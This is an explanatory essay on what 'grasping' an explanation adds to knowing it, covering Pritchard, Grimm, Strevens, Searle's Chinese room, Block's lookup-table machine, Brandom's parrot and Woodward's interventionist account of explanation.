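# Grasping in theories of understanding, and whether it is more than reliable inference

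## What grasping is supposed to add to a correct explanation

Philosophers who write about understanding mostly agree that a person can know the correct explanation of something and still not understand it, because they have not "grasped" the explanation. They disagree about what grasping is, and their proposals range from a set of skills to a kind of conscious experience. Some think grasping an explanation is nothing more than knowing it well.

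A standard example comes from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard's *Knowledge, Understanding and Epistemic Value* (2009). A family's house burns down, and the fire officer tells the parent that faulty wiring caused the fire. When the parent's young son asks why the house burned down, the parent repeats the officer's explanation. The boy's answer comes from an expert through his parent, and he has no reason to doubt it. But he has "no conception of how faulty wiring might cause a fire", as Pritchard writes in a passage that Stephen Grimm quotes in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*. Pritchard concludes that the boy knows why his house burned down but does not understand why.

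The boy lacks *understanding-why*, which is understanding why something is so, as opposed to knowing that it is so. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* distinguishes it from understanding that something is the case (John understands that he needs to meet Harold at two) and from understanding a whole subject, such as politics. It is also called "explanatory understanding", and Kareem Khalifa's *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge* uses the two terms as synonyms. *Grasp* is the name for whatever relation a thinker must have to a correct explanation, beyond possessing or believing it, to understand.

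Grimm (2009), in *Understanding*, gives a more ordinary example, in which someone hears from a reliable witness that a cup of coffee spilled because a woman's knee jostled the table. That person could know the cause on the witness's word and still be unable to say whether a harder knock would also have spilled the coffee, or whether it would have spilled with no knock at all. Grimm accepts that people who learn a cause can usually answer such questions, and claims only that someone could know the cause without being able to answer them. This hardly ever happens in real life, so the argument relies on a slightly strange character who accepts what the witness says and infers nothing further from it.

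Critics can use that strangeness to challenge the example. Grimm himself wonders whether Pritchard's boy knows as much as Pritchard allows. A child who has no sense of what the words involve might be repeating them like a parrot, or he might believe only that whatever the fire officer said is true. In either case, he does not know that the wiring caused the fire, so the example is not one of knowledge without understanding.

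Grimm does not insist on this. His main complaint is that Pritchard requires too much for understanding. If the boy does see that the house would still be standing had the wires been sound, Grimm would credit him with some understanding, though less than the fire officer has. He compares the boy to a cook who knows that the onions she is chopping are making her eyes water. She understands why they are watering, though a chemist who can name the sulphur compounds understands it better. If the cook's ignorance of chemistry disqualified her, the chemist's ignorance of some deeper physics might disqualify him too, and hardly anybody would understand anything. In *Knowledge and understanding*, Pritchard (2014) called Grimm's proposal ingenious but argued that it fails.

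The two are closer than this suggests. They disagree about how much the boy has to add to what his parent told him, but they agree that he has no understanding if he only accepts the sentence as true.

An explanation can give understanding even when it comes from somebody else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) reports another of Grimm's examples, in which you ask a friend why she is late and she says "traffic". That one word is enough for you to understand why she is late, because you already knew how traffic affects a journey. The boy has no comparable knowledge of wires, current and heat, so the same kind of remark gives him much less understanding.

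### How understanding came back into philosophy

Plato and Aristotle prized a state they called *episteme*, which translators long rendered as "knowledge". Since about 1980, several scholars have argued that "understanding" is a closer translation, because for Aristotle a person with *episteme* had to grasp a thing's cause as well as know the thing. Modern epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, instead concentrated on single items of knowledge, such as that it is raining, which a person can have while knowing very little else.

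Carl Hempel gave philosophers of science a more definite reason to leave understanding alone. In the 1960s he treated an explanation as an argument. To explain why a metal bar rusted, one states the conditions (the damp air, what the bar is made of) and a law connecting such conditions with rust, from which it follows that the bar rusted. Whether such an argument is good does not depend on anyone's state of mind. In Hempel's day, "understanding" meant something like a feeling of familiarity or satisfaction, and he pointed out that a bad explanation can produce that feeling. An answer may end someone's puzzlement and still have no testable implications. So he set understanding aside as a psychological matter.

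This argument against relying on the feeling is hard to fault, but it is weaker as an argument against studying understanding. Michael Friedman pointed out in 1974 that knowledge also has a psychological side, since one has to believe what one knows, yet few people conclude that knowledge is merely subjective. Jaegwon Kim added that people want explanations because they want to understand. A theory of explanation that ignores understanding therefore leaves out the purpose of explanation.

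The revival came mostly from epistemologists. Linda Zagzebski, whose "Recovering Understanding" appeared in 2001, complained that her colleagues had focused on knowledge and neglected other goods that people prize, including understanding. In a later work quoted by Grimm, she held that understanding involves grasping how parts relate to other parts, and perhaps to the whole, rather than a single proposition (a claim that can be true or false). Jonathan Kvanvig contrasted understanding with knowledge more sharply in *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* (2003). He thought both require truth, but that knowledge also depends on a non-accidental link between mind and world, whereas understanding depends on the person having put the pieces of information together and seeing how they bear on each other. Kvanvig was thinking more of whole subjects than of single why-questions,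 but writers on understanding-why adopted the vocabulary of grasping and seeing connections.

Philosophers began talking about grasping without much of a theory of it. Grimm (2005) complained in *Understanding as an Epistemic Goal* that they kept saying that people "see" or "grasp" how things fit together, and that what this involves "is usually left to the imagination".

### The simple view

In *No Understanding without Explanation*, the philosopher of science Michael Strevens (2013) holds that a person has scientific understanding of a phenomenon if and only if they grasp a correct scientific explanation of it. He calls this the simple view.

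For Strevens, an *explanation* is a set of propositions with a certain structure, and theories of explanation differ over the structure. Hempel held that the propositions must form an argument from laws, while others hold that they must trace causes. Strevens thinks his view can work with almost any of these theories. To grasp an explanation is to grasp that the things it describes are so and that they are related in the way the structure requires. A philosopher who takes this approach first works out what makes an explanation correct, then uses the result to say what understanding is. Some have hoped instead to judge theories of explanation by whether the explanations that meet their standards produce understanding. Bradford Skow, in *Against understanding (as a condition on explanation)*, argues that the theories cannot be judged this way.

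Strevens argues that someone can know a correct explanation without understanding, using a case that improves on the house fire. His case assumes that Newton's physics is true. Someone knows Newton's laws of motion and his law of gravity. She also knows, from a reliable source, that these laws and certain background conditions entail Kepler's laws, which describe how the planets orbit the sun. She therefore knows every proposition in the explanation and knows that they form a valid argument. She could still fail to understand why the planets move as Kepler said, either because she has only a vague idea of what Newton's second law means or because she knows what every law means but can't see how the conclusion follows from them.

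The boy in the burned house had only one short "because" sentence, and a few more facts about wiring would probably help him. Strevens's character already knows every fact in the explanation. She also knows that its premises entail Kepler's laws, so telling her that would not help. Grimm makes the related point that accepting an argument's premises is different from seeing that its conclusion follows, and that accepting any number of further claims does not amount to seeing it. He takes this point from Paul Boghossian, who took it from Lewis Carroll's dialogue between Achilles and the Tortoise.

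Strevens says that she does not directly apprehend the facts and their connections. He describes this apprehension as a kind of understanding *that*. In his example, you can be vividly aware that the cat is on the mat without having any idea how it got there. He uses understanding-that to define understanding-why, and the definition is not circular because the two are different states. But he leaves grasping itself unexplained in that paper, calling it the fundamental relation between mind and world and saying that its nature may be the deepest question in philosophy.

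Strevens's simple view from 2013, that understanding is grasping a correct explanation, is still a useful frame. According to Strevens, Khalifa holds nearly the same view, with knowledge in place of grasp. Other philosophers' proposals for what to put there fall into modal, ability, knowledge, phenomenal and recognition accounts. In *Grasp and Scientific Understanding* (2024), Strevens called the word "grasp" a placeholder and proposed his own recognition account.

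### What grasp is, what shows it and how it feels

A good deal of confusion in this literature comes from failing to distinguish what grasping is, what counts as evidence of it, and what it feels like.

A teacher who wants to know whether a pupil understands why the tides rise asks the pupil to explain it, or to say what would happen if the moon were further away. Hardly anyone would object to this method, but good answers might be only *signs* of grasp, as a high temperature is a sign of infection, or they might be manifestations of an ability that *is* the grasp. Strevens traces the second idea to the American pragmatists and the later Wittgenstein. In *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding*, Ylikoski (2009) states outright that understanding is an ability and not a sensation, and that a person who understands something can make all kinds of correct inferences about it, many of them about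 what would have happened had things been different. If Ylikoski is right, someone who has the whole ability has the understanding, with nothing further required, but if the answers are only signs, a pupil might answer every question correctly and still not understand.

Any single test of grasping can pass someone who lacks it or fail someone who has it. Peter Lipton described a man who plays with an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, and comes to understand why planets sometimes appear to move backwards across the sky. He cannot put what he has learned into words and can only show you the orrery. Strevens agrees that the man understands, and concludes that one can grasp an explanation without being able to state it. A test that required a verbal explanation would therefore wrongly fail him.

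The opposite mistake is to credit someone with more understanding than they have, and Strevens (2024) gives an example from school physics. A block slides down a frictionless slope. Gravity pulls it straight down, but the slope also pushes on it at right angles to the surface, and the two forces add up to one that points down the slope. Beginners tend to leave out the push, because the slope doesn't look as if it is doing anything. Suppose a student has learned by rote where to draw the arrow for the push, and she gets every exam question about inclined planes right. Her belief is true and well supported, and she doesn't hold it by luck. Yet she doesn't fully understand why the arrow goes there, and so, Strevens thinks, she doesn't fully understand why the block slides as it does.

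The feeling of understanding is also distinct from understanding itself. Strevens mentions creationists who believe that a great flood carved the Grand Canyon in about a year. They surely feel they understand how the canyon formed, but they do not understand it. The philosopher of science Henk de Regt argued in the 2000s that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this distinction with helping to make understanding respectable again.

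De Regt's point leaves open whether grasping involves consciousness, because the feeling he had in mind is the "aha!", the sense of having understood. *Phenomenal consciousness* is much broader, covering what it is like to be in any mental state. One could agree that the "aha!" proves nothing and still hold that to grasp a claim is to have a conscious experience with that claim as its content. In Strevens's 2013 example of the cat on the mat, you are "entirely conscious" of the cat, the mat and the relation between them, but he didn't say whether that consciousness contributes to the grasping.

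### If every inference is right

*Inferential ability* here means the capacity to draw correct conclusions from a claim, including conclusions about new and hypothetical cases. The boy in the burned house has very little of it when it comes to wiring. He can't say whether a new fuse would have saved the house, or whether the neighbours should worry about their own wires. He also has no picture of how the fire started, and presumably no feeling that the explanation makes sense. Because he lacks everything that a philosopher might identify with grasping, his case is decent evidence that hearing and believing an explanation is not enough for understanding, but it gives no evidence about which of the missing things matters.

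The physics student is a slightly more useful example, because she does draw some of the right conclusions, though only over a narrow range. Strevens adds in a footnote that he would find no fault with a student who could place these forces correctly in unfamiliar set-ups, even if she could not explain why solid objects are rigid, since Newton could not either. This leaves open whether giving correct answers over that wider range would constitute her grasp or only reveal it.

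The question of whether grasping is more than reliable inference turns on whether someone could reliably draw every relevant inference from an explanation, including inferences about cases nobody has shown them, and still lack something. Philosophers who think so have to say what that person lacks, and why anyone should care about it if it never affects the person's answers. If nothing is missing, philosophers still have to explain why the word "grasp" seemed to name something more.

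Such a thinker was imaginary for most of the subject's history. A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text, and usually train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. It can explain why a house with faulty wiring burned down and what a new fuse would have changed, but nobody has established that it has conscious experiences.

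## Reliable responses and right answers without understanding, 1980 to 2000

Before epistemologists took up grasping, philosophers of mind and language described cases of correct responses from people, machines or animals that seem to understand nothing. John Searle imagined a man who follows rules for rearranging symbols without knowing what they mean. Ned Block imagined a machine that looks up every answer in a store instead of working it out. Robert Brandom wrote about a parrot that says "That's red" at the right moments but can infer nothing from it. These cases concern language and thought more than understanding-why, but they are relevant to grasping because someone who doesn't understand the words of an explanation hasn't grasped the explanation.

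### Searle's Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) wanted to refute the claim that certain programs literally understand stories, which was part of a position he called "strong AI". Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written the programs, which answered questions about short stories, including questions that the stories did not settle outright. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Most people will say that he didn't eat it, though this is not in the story. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they contained information about what usually happens in restaurants.

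In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), John Searle imagines himself alone in a locked room. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, with English rules for matching symbols across the batches by shape and for choosing which symbols to hand back. They call the second batch a story, the third batch questions and the symbols he returns answers, but he knows none of this. Eventually the rules become so good, and he follows them so well, that his answers look exactly like a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English. Nobody could tell from the answers alone that he understands the English stories but not the Chinese ones.

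In Searle's example, he runs a program that produces the right answers, but he doesn't know what its symbols mean. Since he understands nothing, he concludes that running a program is never sufficient for understanding. In his view, a program has syntax, meaning rules about the shapes and order of symbols, but no semantics, because nothing in it determines what the symbols are about.

Researchers at Berkeley gave Searle what he calls the systems reply. They said that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but he is only part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the store of symbols, and the whole system does understand. Searle answers by imagining that the man memorises the rules and symbols, does all the work in his head, and works outdoors. The whole system is then inside him, and Searle says he still understands no Chinese. To the suggestion that a subsystem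 in the man's head understands Chinese, Searle replies that the English-speaking part of him knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the supposed Chinese part has only rules about which squiggle follows which. He adds that the only reason to credit the Chinese part with understanding is that its answers are right, and whether right answers are enough is what is in dispute.

Searle's answer that the man could memorise the whole system assumes that if anything inside the man understood Chinese, the man would too. Without that assumption, the man's sincere report in English that he understands no Chinese would not settle whether the system he is running does. *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* also argues that Searle's answer fails, using a simpler room whose behaviour is easier to analyse. But Searle can still fairly complain that the systems reply doesn't by itself give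 any reason to think that the larger system understands.

A group at Yale suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and movable limbs, so that its symbols would be connected to things in the world. Searle observes that this robot reply concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding. He then imagines himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and is still only matching shapes. However, the proposal was that the robot understands, and the man is just a component of it, so Searle's answer works only if his answer to the systems reply does.

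Searle accepts that machines can understand, since he thinks brains are machines that do. He thinks brains understand because of their biological causal powers. Even a program that simulated every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain, he argues, would copy only the form of that activity and would lack those powers.

### Block's table of conversations

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block attacked a definition of intelligence inspired by the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block first improved the definition so that it did not depend on how gullible the judge is. He defined intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. "Intelligence" here means having thought or reason at all, as opposed to being clever.

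He then describes a machine that meets the definition. There are only finitely many strings of sentences that anyone could type in an hour. A large team of programmers finds and records all those that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly. They might do this by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types that string's second sentence. After the interrogator's next remark, it finds the strings that begin with all three sentences so far, picks one and types its fourth. This machine is a *lookup table*, a stored list that pairs every input with an output, so it retrieves its answers instead of working them out.

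Block says that this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. Two systems could match in everything they do, and everything they would do if asked other questions, yet only one of them might be intelligent. He allows that Martians who reasoned by methods quite unlike ours would still be intelligent, but he thinks searching a list is too simple a process to qualify. He admits he can't say exactly what a richer process would need.

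Block says in a footnote that the machine would be just as unintelligent if its table had been produced by a cosmic accident, with no programmers, so on his view it doesn't fail only because its replies are second-hand. *Behaviorism and psychologism* objects that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows its lack of intelligence. That behaviour has at least one apparent gap, since a machine whose programmers finished last year cannot discuss this week's news. Block replies that an intelligent castaway couldn't discuss it either.

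#### The size of the table

Suppose the vocabulary is 10,000 words and the whole exchange lasts only 100 words. There are 10,000 options for each word, so the number of possible strings is

10,000^100 = (10^4)^100 = 10^400.

The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Storing one string on each atom would therefore take 10^320 universes.

Most of those strings are gibberish, so this overstates what the programmers need. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, allows five bits of information for each English word, or 32 equally likely options. A 100-word exchange then has 32^100 possible strings, or about 10^150. Block also describes a smaller machine that stores a branching tree with one reply to each possible remark, so that only the interrogator's words multiply the branches. If the interrogator supplies half of the 100 words, the two reductions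 together leave about 10^75 branches, which is fewer than the atoms in the universe. But doubling the exchange to 200 words squares that number, bringing it back to 10^150. For an hour's conversation, Block suggests 10^1500 strings, based on what he admits is an arbitrary guess about how many sentences make sense.

Shieber asks how long a conversation a table could sustain. People speak about 200 words a minute, so at five bits a word the number of possible conversations doubles roughly 17 times a second. A table as big as the universe, with one bit in every cube a Planck length (about 10^-35 metres) across, could cover about 37 seconds of conversation. If the universe were ten times older and correspondingly larger, the table would last less than a second more. Allowing for the time a signal needs to cross the table lowers the limit to about 27 seconds. A table one mile in radius, with a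 more realistic storage density, could cover less than six seconds.

Block anticipated the objection that his machine is physically impossible. He replies that he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and that a logically possible counterexample is enough to refute such a claim. He also wonders whether matter somewhere might be infinitely divisible, in which case the tapes could fit inside a head, and he suggests shrinking the vocabulary to the 850 words of Basic English. The smaller vocabulary doesn't help much, since 850^100 is still about 10^293. Block concedes that such tricks only postpone the combinatorial explosion.

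Block and Shieber can both be right. If Block's intuition about the table is sound, intelligence does not consist in giving the right answers. Shieber's calculation shows that a machine that held a long, unrestricted conversation could not be taking its answers from a table, so those answers would be good evidence about its workings. Shieber's result matters more for assessing machines that exist, because we can learn little from an impossible machine about how feasible ones produce good answers.

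Even a machine that doesn't use a lookup table may not be reasoning. Block also imagines a computer that calculates the motion of every particle in your body and types whatever your fingers would have typed. This computer doesn't need an enormous table of responses, but Block suspects that it isn't thinking either, though he admits that his argument for this is incomplete.

The size of the table also depends on the range of the test. The physics student who learned by rote where to draw the arrows is using a lookup table small enough to memorize, because exams about inclined planes don't vary much. But a table for adding twenty ten-digit numbers would need about 10^200 entries, whereas the method of carrying digits fits on a page. A pupil who reliably gets such sums right, whichever numbers the teacher picks, therefore has some method for adding.

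The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested to Block that the definition of intelligence should require producing sensible replies without an exponential explosion of search. Block answered that this concedes his point, because it adds a condition on the internal process. That seems right, even if every feasible machine would have to meet that condition.

### Brandom's parrot

In *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, the first chapter of *Articulating Reasons* (2000), Brandom develops an idea of the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. His example is a parrot trained to say "That's red" whenever something red is in view, as reliably as any human observer. The parrot and the human have the same ability to respond differently to different things. A thermostat has it too, and so does a lump of iron, which rusts in some surroundings and not in others.

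The parrot can't treat "That's red" as following from "That's scarlet", as implying "That's coloured" or as ruling out "That's green". For Brandom, grasping a concept means having practical mastery of the inferences that involve it, which requires being able to tell what follows from applying the concept, what would justify applying it and what would be incompatible with it. His position is a form of *inferentialism*, which holds that claims get their content from their role in reasoning. Philosophers have more often started with what words stand for and used that to explain which inferences are good.

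So nobody can have just one concept, since grasping "red" takes some grasp of "coloured" and "green". The inferences needn't rely on formal logic. In Brandom's examples, someone who grasps "west" and "east" and hears that Pittsburgh is west of Princeton will conclude that Princeton is east of Pittsburgh, and someone who grasps "lightning" will expect thunder. This mastery is a kind of know-how, so a person can have it without being able to state the rules. But Sellars ties it to the use of words. That makes Lipton's man with the orrery an awkward case, because he understands the planets' motions but can't put his understanding into words.

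The boy in the burned house understands "faulty wiring" little better than the parrot understands "red", because he can infer so little from it. Inferentialism explains his failure well. It can also explain why understanding comes in degrees, as with the cook and the chemist, because a person can master more or fewer of the relevant inferences.

The parrot presumably also has a visual experience of red. In *The Centrality of Sellars' Two-Ply Account of Observation*, Brandom distinguishes sentience, which animals share with us, from sapience, which requires concepts. He says that for Sellars's purposes sentience makes no essential cognitive difference. If the parrot has the experience and still lacks the concept, experience and a reliable response together are not sufficient for grasping the concept. The example doesn't show that experience is unnecessary, because nobody in it grasps the concept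 without having the experience.

### Inferential behaviour and inferential process

Block's machine may be a counterexample to the idea, suggested by the parrot example, that inferential ability is the mark of grasp. The machine would pass every test that the parrot fails. If asked whether scarlet things are coloured, it would type "yes", and it would answer questions about fuses and fires equally well. If it grasps nothing, even perfect inferential behaviour is not enough for grasp.

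*Inferential behaviour* is giving the answers that correct inference would give. An *inferential process* reaches those answers by working out some claims from others. Suppose someone alters one of the thousands of conversations about the burned house in Block's table, so that the machine replies that the wiring was sound. In all the others, it will still give the wiring as the cause, because each conversation is a separate entry. A person who came to believe that the wiring was sound would also change her answers about the fuse, the insurance claim and the neighbours' houses, because she works them all out from what she believes about the wiring. The interrogator can't detect this difference from the original machine's replies, but someone who could interfere with the machine's workings would find it immediately.

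In the definition of inferential ability as a capacity to "draw" correct conclusions, "draw" could mean either giving the right answers or deriving one claim from another. Brandom's notion of practical mastery is ambiguous in the same way, and Block's machine has such mastery only in the first sense. But Brandom also says that to make a claim is to commit oneself to it and to be open to demands for reasons, and he could deny that a lookup table commits itself to anything.

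Searle thinks no formal program is sufficient for understanding, however it reaches its answers. Schank's programs combined a story with information about restaurants to reach answers that the story left out, and Searle still thought they understood nothing. Block holds that some systems that manipulate symbols by rule are intelligent, and that others are not because the causal relations among their states don't mirror those among our mental states. So whether a language model resembles a lookup table matters a great deal to Block, but Searle would deny that running its program is enough for understanding, whatever we learned about the program.

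## Grasp as a sense of how things would vary, from 2003

A person who can draw correct conclusions from an explanation may still draw the wrong sort for understanding why something happened. From "faulty wiring caused the fire" it follows that something caused the fire, but a boy who can infer this is no closer to understanding why his house burned down. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher of science James Woodward developed a theory of explanation that picks out a more useful class of inferences, those about what would have happened if things had been different. Woodward was writing mainly about causes and explanations, but Stephen Grimm and others used his theory to say what grasping is. On their *modal account*, to grasp an explanation is to appreciate how one thing would vary if another were different. ("Modal" is the philosophers' word for claims about what could, must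 or would be so.)

### What-if questions

Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, had already set out the core of the theory, using a textbook explanation of the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire. The physicist divides the wire into tiny segments, uses Coulomb's law to find what each contributes to the field, and adds up the contributions. The result is

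E = λ / (2πε₀r),

where E is the strength of the field, λ the charge on each metre of wire, r the distance from the wire and ε₀ a constant. Hempel would have approved, because this is a valid argument from a law of nature. Woodward was interested in something else. The equation also shows that twice the charge would give twice the field, and that the field would be half as strong at twice the distance. It shows that copper and iron wires would give the same field, and the same method works for a coil or a sphere. Woodward held that an explanation succeeds if and only if it provides answers to a range of such questions.

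Woodward's account deals with a well-known problem for Hempel, which Woodward takes from Wesley Salmon. A man takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. The generalisation that men who take these pills don't become pregnant is perfectly reliable, so we can deduce the outcome from it. But the pills don't explain the outcome, because he would not have become pregnant without them either.

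*Counterfactual dependence* holds between two things when a change in one would have made a difference to the other. Some counterfactual dependence explains nothing. When air pressure drops, a barometer's needle falls and a storm follows. In one sense, the storm would not have come if the needle had stayed up, because the needle would have stayed up only if the pressure had. But holding the needle up would not prevent the storm. Woodward therefore counts only changes produced by an *intervention*, which Woodward (2000) describes as an idealised experimental manipulation.

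The computer scientist Judea Pearl has a notation for the difference. He writes P(storm | needle low) for the probability of a storm given that someone observes a low needle, and P(storm | do(needle low)) for its probability if someone sets the needle low. The first is higher than the ordinary probability of a storm, and the second is equal to it. Somebody who had watched the barometer for years might predict storms very reliably, as long as nobody touched the instrument, and still believe that she could stop a storm by holding the needle in place. She wouldn't understand why storms happen.

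The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the definition of an intervention that Woodward adopted in 2003 and in a paper with Christopher Hitchcock. Suppose we want to know whether X causes Y. A process I is an intervention on X with respect to Y if it meets four conditions:

1. I is the only cause of X's value, so X's usual causes no longer affect it.
2. I does not cause Y by any route that bypasses X.
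3. Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
4. I leaves Y's other causes unchanged, except for any that lie on the path from I through X to Y.

A drug trial can fail the second condition if being given a pill makes patients feel better whatever the pill contains. The definition doesn't require a human being, so a natural process could be an intervention. Because the definition uses the word "cause", Woodward cannot reduce causation to something else. He replies that we can still use the definition to find out whether X causes Y, because we don't need that answer to know whether the four conditions hold.

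### A seesaw

A seesaw with its pivot in the middle balances when

m₁ × d₁ = m₂ × d₂,

where m₁ and m₂ are the children's masses and d₁ and d₂ their distances from the pivot. A 30 kg child sitting 2 m from the pivot balances a 40 kg child at 1.5 m, because both products are 60.

Suppose the second child moves to 1 m. For this to be an intervention on his position, nothing else that affects the balance may change too. His mother could lift him and put him down there. If she leaned on the plank while doing this, she would break the second condition. If a teacher moved both children at once to keep the plank level, that would break the third, and we might wrongly conclude that where he sits makes no difference.

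After a proper intervention moves the boy from 1.5 m to 1 m, the products are 60 and 40, and the lighter child's end goes down. Woodward measures the effect of a change by comparing outcomes under two interventions. The gap between the products is 60 − 60 = 0 with the boy at 1.5 m and 60 − 40 = 20 with him at 1 m, so the move makes a difference of 20 kilogram-metres. A mass of 60 kg would balance the first child from 1 m, since 30 × 2 = 60 × 1. Or the 40 kg boy could stay at 1 m and the first child could move in to 40/30, or about 1.33 m. The colour of the plank doesn't appear in the equation, and neither does the strength of gravity, so the same children would balance at the same places on the moon.

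The equation would give wrong answers if someone slid the plank along so that the pivot was no longer in the middle, because the plank's own weight would then matter. Woodward calls a generalisation *invariant* if it continues to hold under some range of interventions. A generalisation that is invariant over only a limited range can still explain things within that range, which is how he accounts for explanation in fields such as economics that have few real laws.

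A second person might never have seen the equation but have memorised a hundred balanced pairs, including 30 kg at 2 m with 40 kg at 1.5 m. She can say what mass is needed at 1 m as quickly as anybody, but only if her list happens to include 30 kg at 2 m with 60 kg at 1 m. Her list covers few of the possible arrangements. If children weigh a whole number of kilograms from 20 to 60 and can sit every 10 cm from 0.5 m to 2.5 m, there are 41 × 21 = 861 possibilities on each side and 861² = 741,321 arrangements in all. She also can't tell from her list which end of an unbalanced seesaw will go down. She might eventually notice that the products of mass and distance always match, but then she would have discovered the dependence and would no longer need the list.

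### Grimm on grasping and assent

Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge?*, used Woodward's idea to distinguish grasping a claim from assenting to it (mentally saying yes). He imagines getting into his car and finding all the gauges dead. A mechanic tells him the cause is a bad ignition switch. Grimm has an excellent reason to accept this, but he has no idea how a bad switch could affect the gauges.

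Grimm then argues that you can "pile up assents as high as you like without getting a grasping". A pupil, for example, can accept every step of a teacher's proof on trust without seeing why the theorem holds. He suggests that the pupil lacks Woodward's ability to answer what-if questions. He also borrows a phrase from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who describes this ability as anticipating that "wiggling" one variable will wiggle another. This would explain why people value understanding so much, since someone who knows what an outcome depends on is in a good position to change it.

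A referee objected that the driver does understand something, namely that the gauges would have worked if the switch had been sound. Grimm was sympathetic and allowed that nobody can meaningfully accept a "because" claim without some sense of what would have been different. He concluded that we need not choose between belief and grasp, since some beliefs are bare assents and others include grasping.

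In his chapter *Understanding*, drafted in 2009 and published in 2011, Grimm went back to the literal meaning of "grasp". We can grasp a baseball by taking hold of it, or grasp a simple system of levers by moving one and watching what the others do. He thinks the second sense is the better model for the mind. To grasp how the spilled coffee depended on the knock to the table is to be able to anticipate what would have happened with a different knock, or with none. He calls this a "modal sense or ability".

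Someone can have a sense of how things would vary and apply it to a false story. Grimm describes a shaman in a coffee shop who believes that he spilled the coffee by willing it. The shaman can say that the cup would have stayed upright if he had not willed it to fall. His answers fit together and make sense to him, but he doesn't understand why the coffee spilled, because the spill did not depend on his will.

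### What a person grasps

Grimm returned to the subject in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes* (2014), where he defends the old idea that to understand why something happened is to know its cause. A father might know that his son has hives and can't breathe properly, and that the boy has just eaten peanuts, without connecting the two. On what Grimm calls the propositional model, the father only needs to know one more proposition, that the boy is having the reaction because he ate the peanuts. Grimm attributes this model to David Lewis and Jaegwon Kim, among others. He thinks it is why Pritchard's house fire looks like a case of knowing a cause without understanding.

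His main argument against it comes from knowledge of necessary truths. If a calculator tells you that 207 + 86 = 293, you know a necessary truth, but you don't know it *a priori*, or by reason alone. If a mathematician adds that the sum is necessarily 293, you can take that on trust too, and still lack the insight that it could not be anything else. Following Laurence BonJour, Grimm holds that the object of this insight is a relation and not a proposition. When you see that a surface can't be red and green all over, you first see how one colour excludes the other, and only then accept the sentence that describes this.

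Grimm thinks a person can know a cause in two ways. The boy can merely accept the sentence about the wiring, or he can see how different wiring would have affected the fire. Only the second is understanding, and it comes in degrees because some people can answer more what-if questions than others.

The argument is good evidence that accepting a sentence on trust is different from seeing why it is true, but weaker evidence about what is grasped. "If the wires had been sound, the house would still be standing" is itself a proposition, and it seems to be exactly what the boy sees when he understands. A defender of the propositional model could say that the boy needs to know more propositions, in particular ones about what would have happened if things had been different. Grimm would answer that the boy could take those on trust too. That seems right, but it shows only that he must know them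 in the right way.

Grimm's view of what we grasp has varied. In the earlier chapter, he leaned towards an abstract representation, a miniature model of how the parts of a system depend on each other. He pointed out that people can understand Greek mythology, although there is no real system for them to grasp. In 2014, he said that we grasp the relation in the world, but conceded in a footnote that a mental model might be the better candidate, since people sometimes seem to see relations that don't exist. A model also fits his comparison with levers, because you can change one part of it and see what happens to the rest.

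Some explanations are not causal in the ordinary sense. Xanthippe became a widow because Socrates died, but his death did not cause her widowhood in that sense. Grimm takes this example from Kim and concludes that we grasp dependence in general, of which causal dependence is one kind. Mathematics is harder for him to account for, because the sum of 207 and 86 would be 293 whatever else had been different, so it is hard to say what varies. On the standard theory of counterfactuals, any claim about what would follow from an impossibility is trivially true, so asking "what if the sum had been 294?" is useless as a test. The best reply is to vary the example instead, which involves nothing impossible. A pupil who understands why two odd numbers have an even sum can say what happens if one of them is even.

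### Other versions of the account

Petri Ylikoski is more openly behavioural than Grimm. He holds that understanding consists of knowledge of relations of dependence, which people can demonstrate in three ways. A mechanic can show that she understands an engine by repairing it. An astronomer can't interfere with a comet but can predict where it will go. In science, people must also be able to explain, and Ylikoski follows Woodward in treating explanations as answers to what-if questions. He thinks that having a mental model is probably one of the causes of understanding, but that we judge the model by the person's performance and not the other way round, so anything could underlie the ability "as long as the performance is correct".

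Ned Block's table of conversations directly challenges that last claim, since a machine using it would also answer questions about engines and comets correctly. Ylikoski could reply that the machine has no knowledge of dependence, but then he would need to say what such knowledge is apart from correct performance.

Soazig Le Bihan (2017), in *Enlightening falsehoods*, extends the account from changes within one system to different systems that could produce the same result. In her view, a person has some modal understanding of a phenomenon if and only if they know how to navigate some of its "possibility space". This space contains every structure of dependence that could give rise to the phenomenon or part of it, in our world or another possible one, along with the relations between those structures. For example, the molecules of an ideal gas are points that exert no forces on each other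 at a distance, while those of a van der Waals gas have size and attract each other. The speed of the molecules contributes to the internal energy of both gases, but in the van der Waals gas it is one part of a larger structure. Someone who can move between the two models knows which behaviour depends on which assumption.

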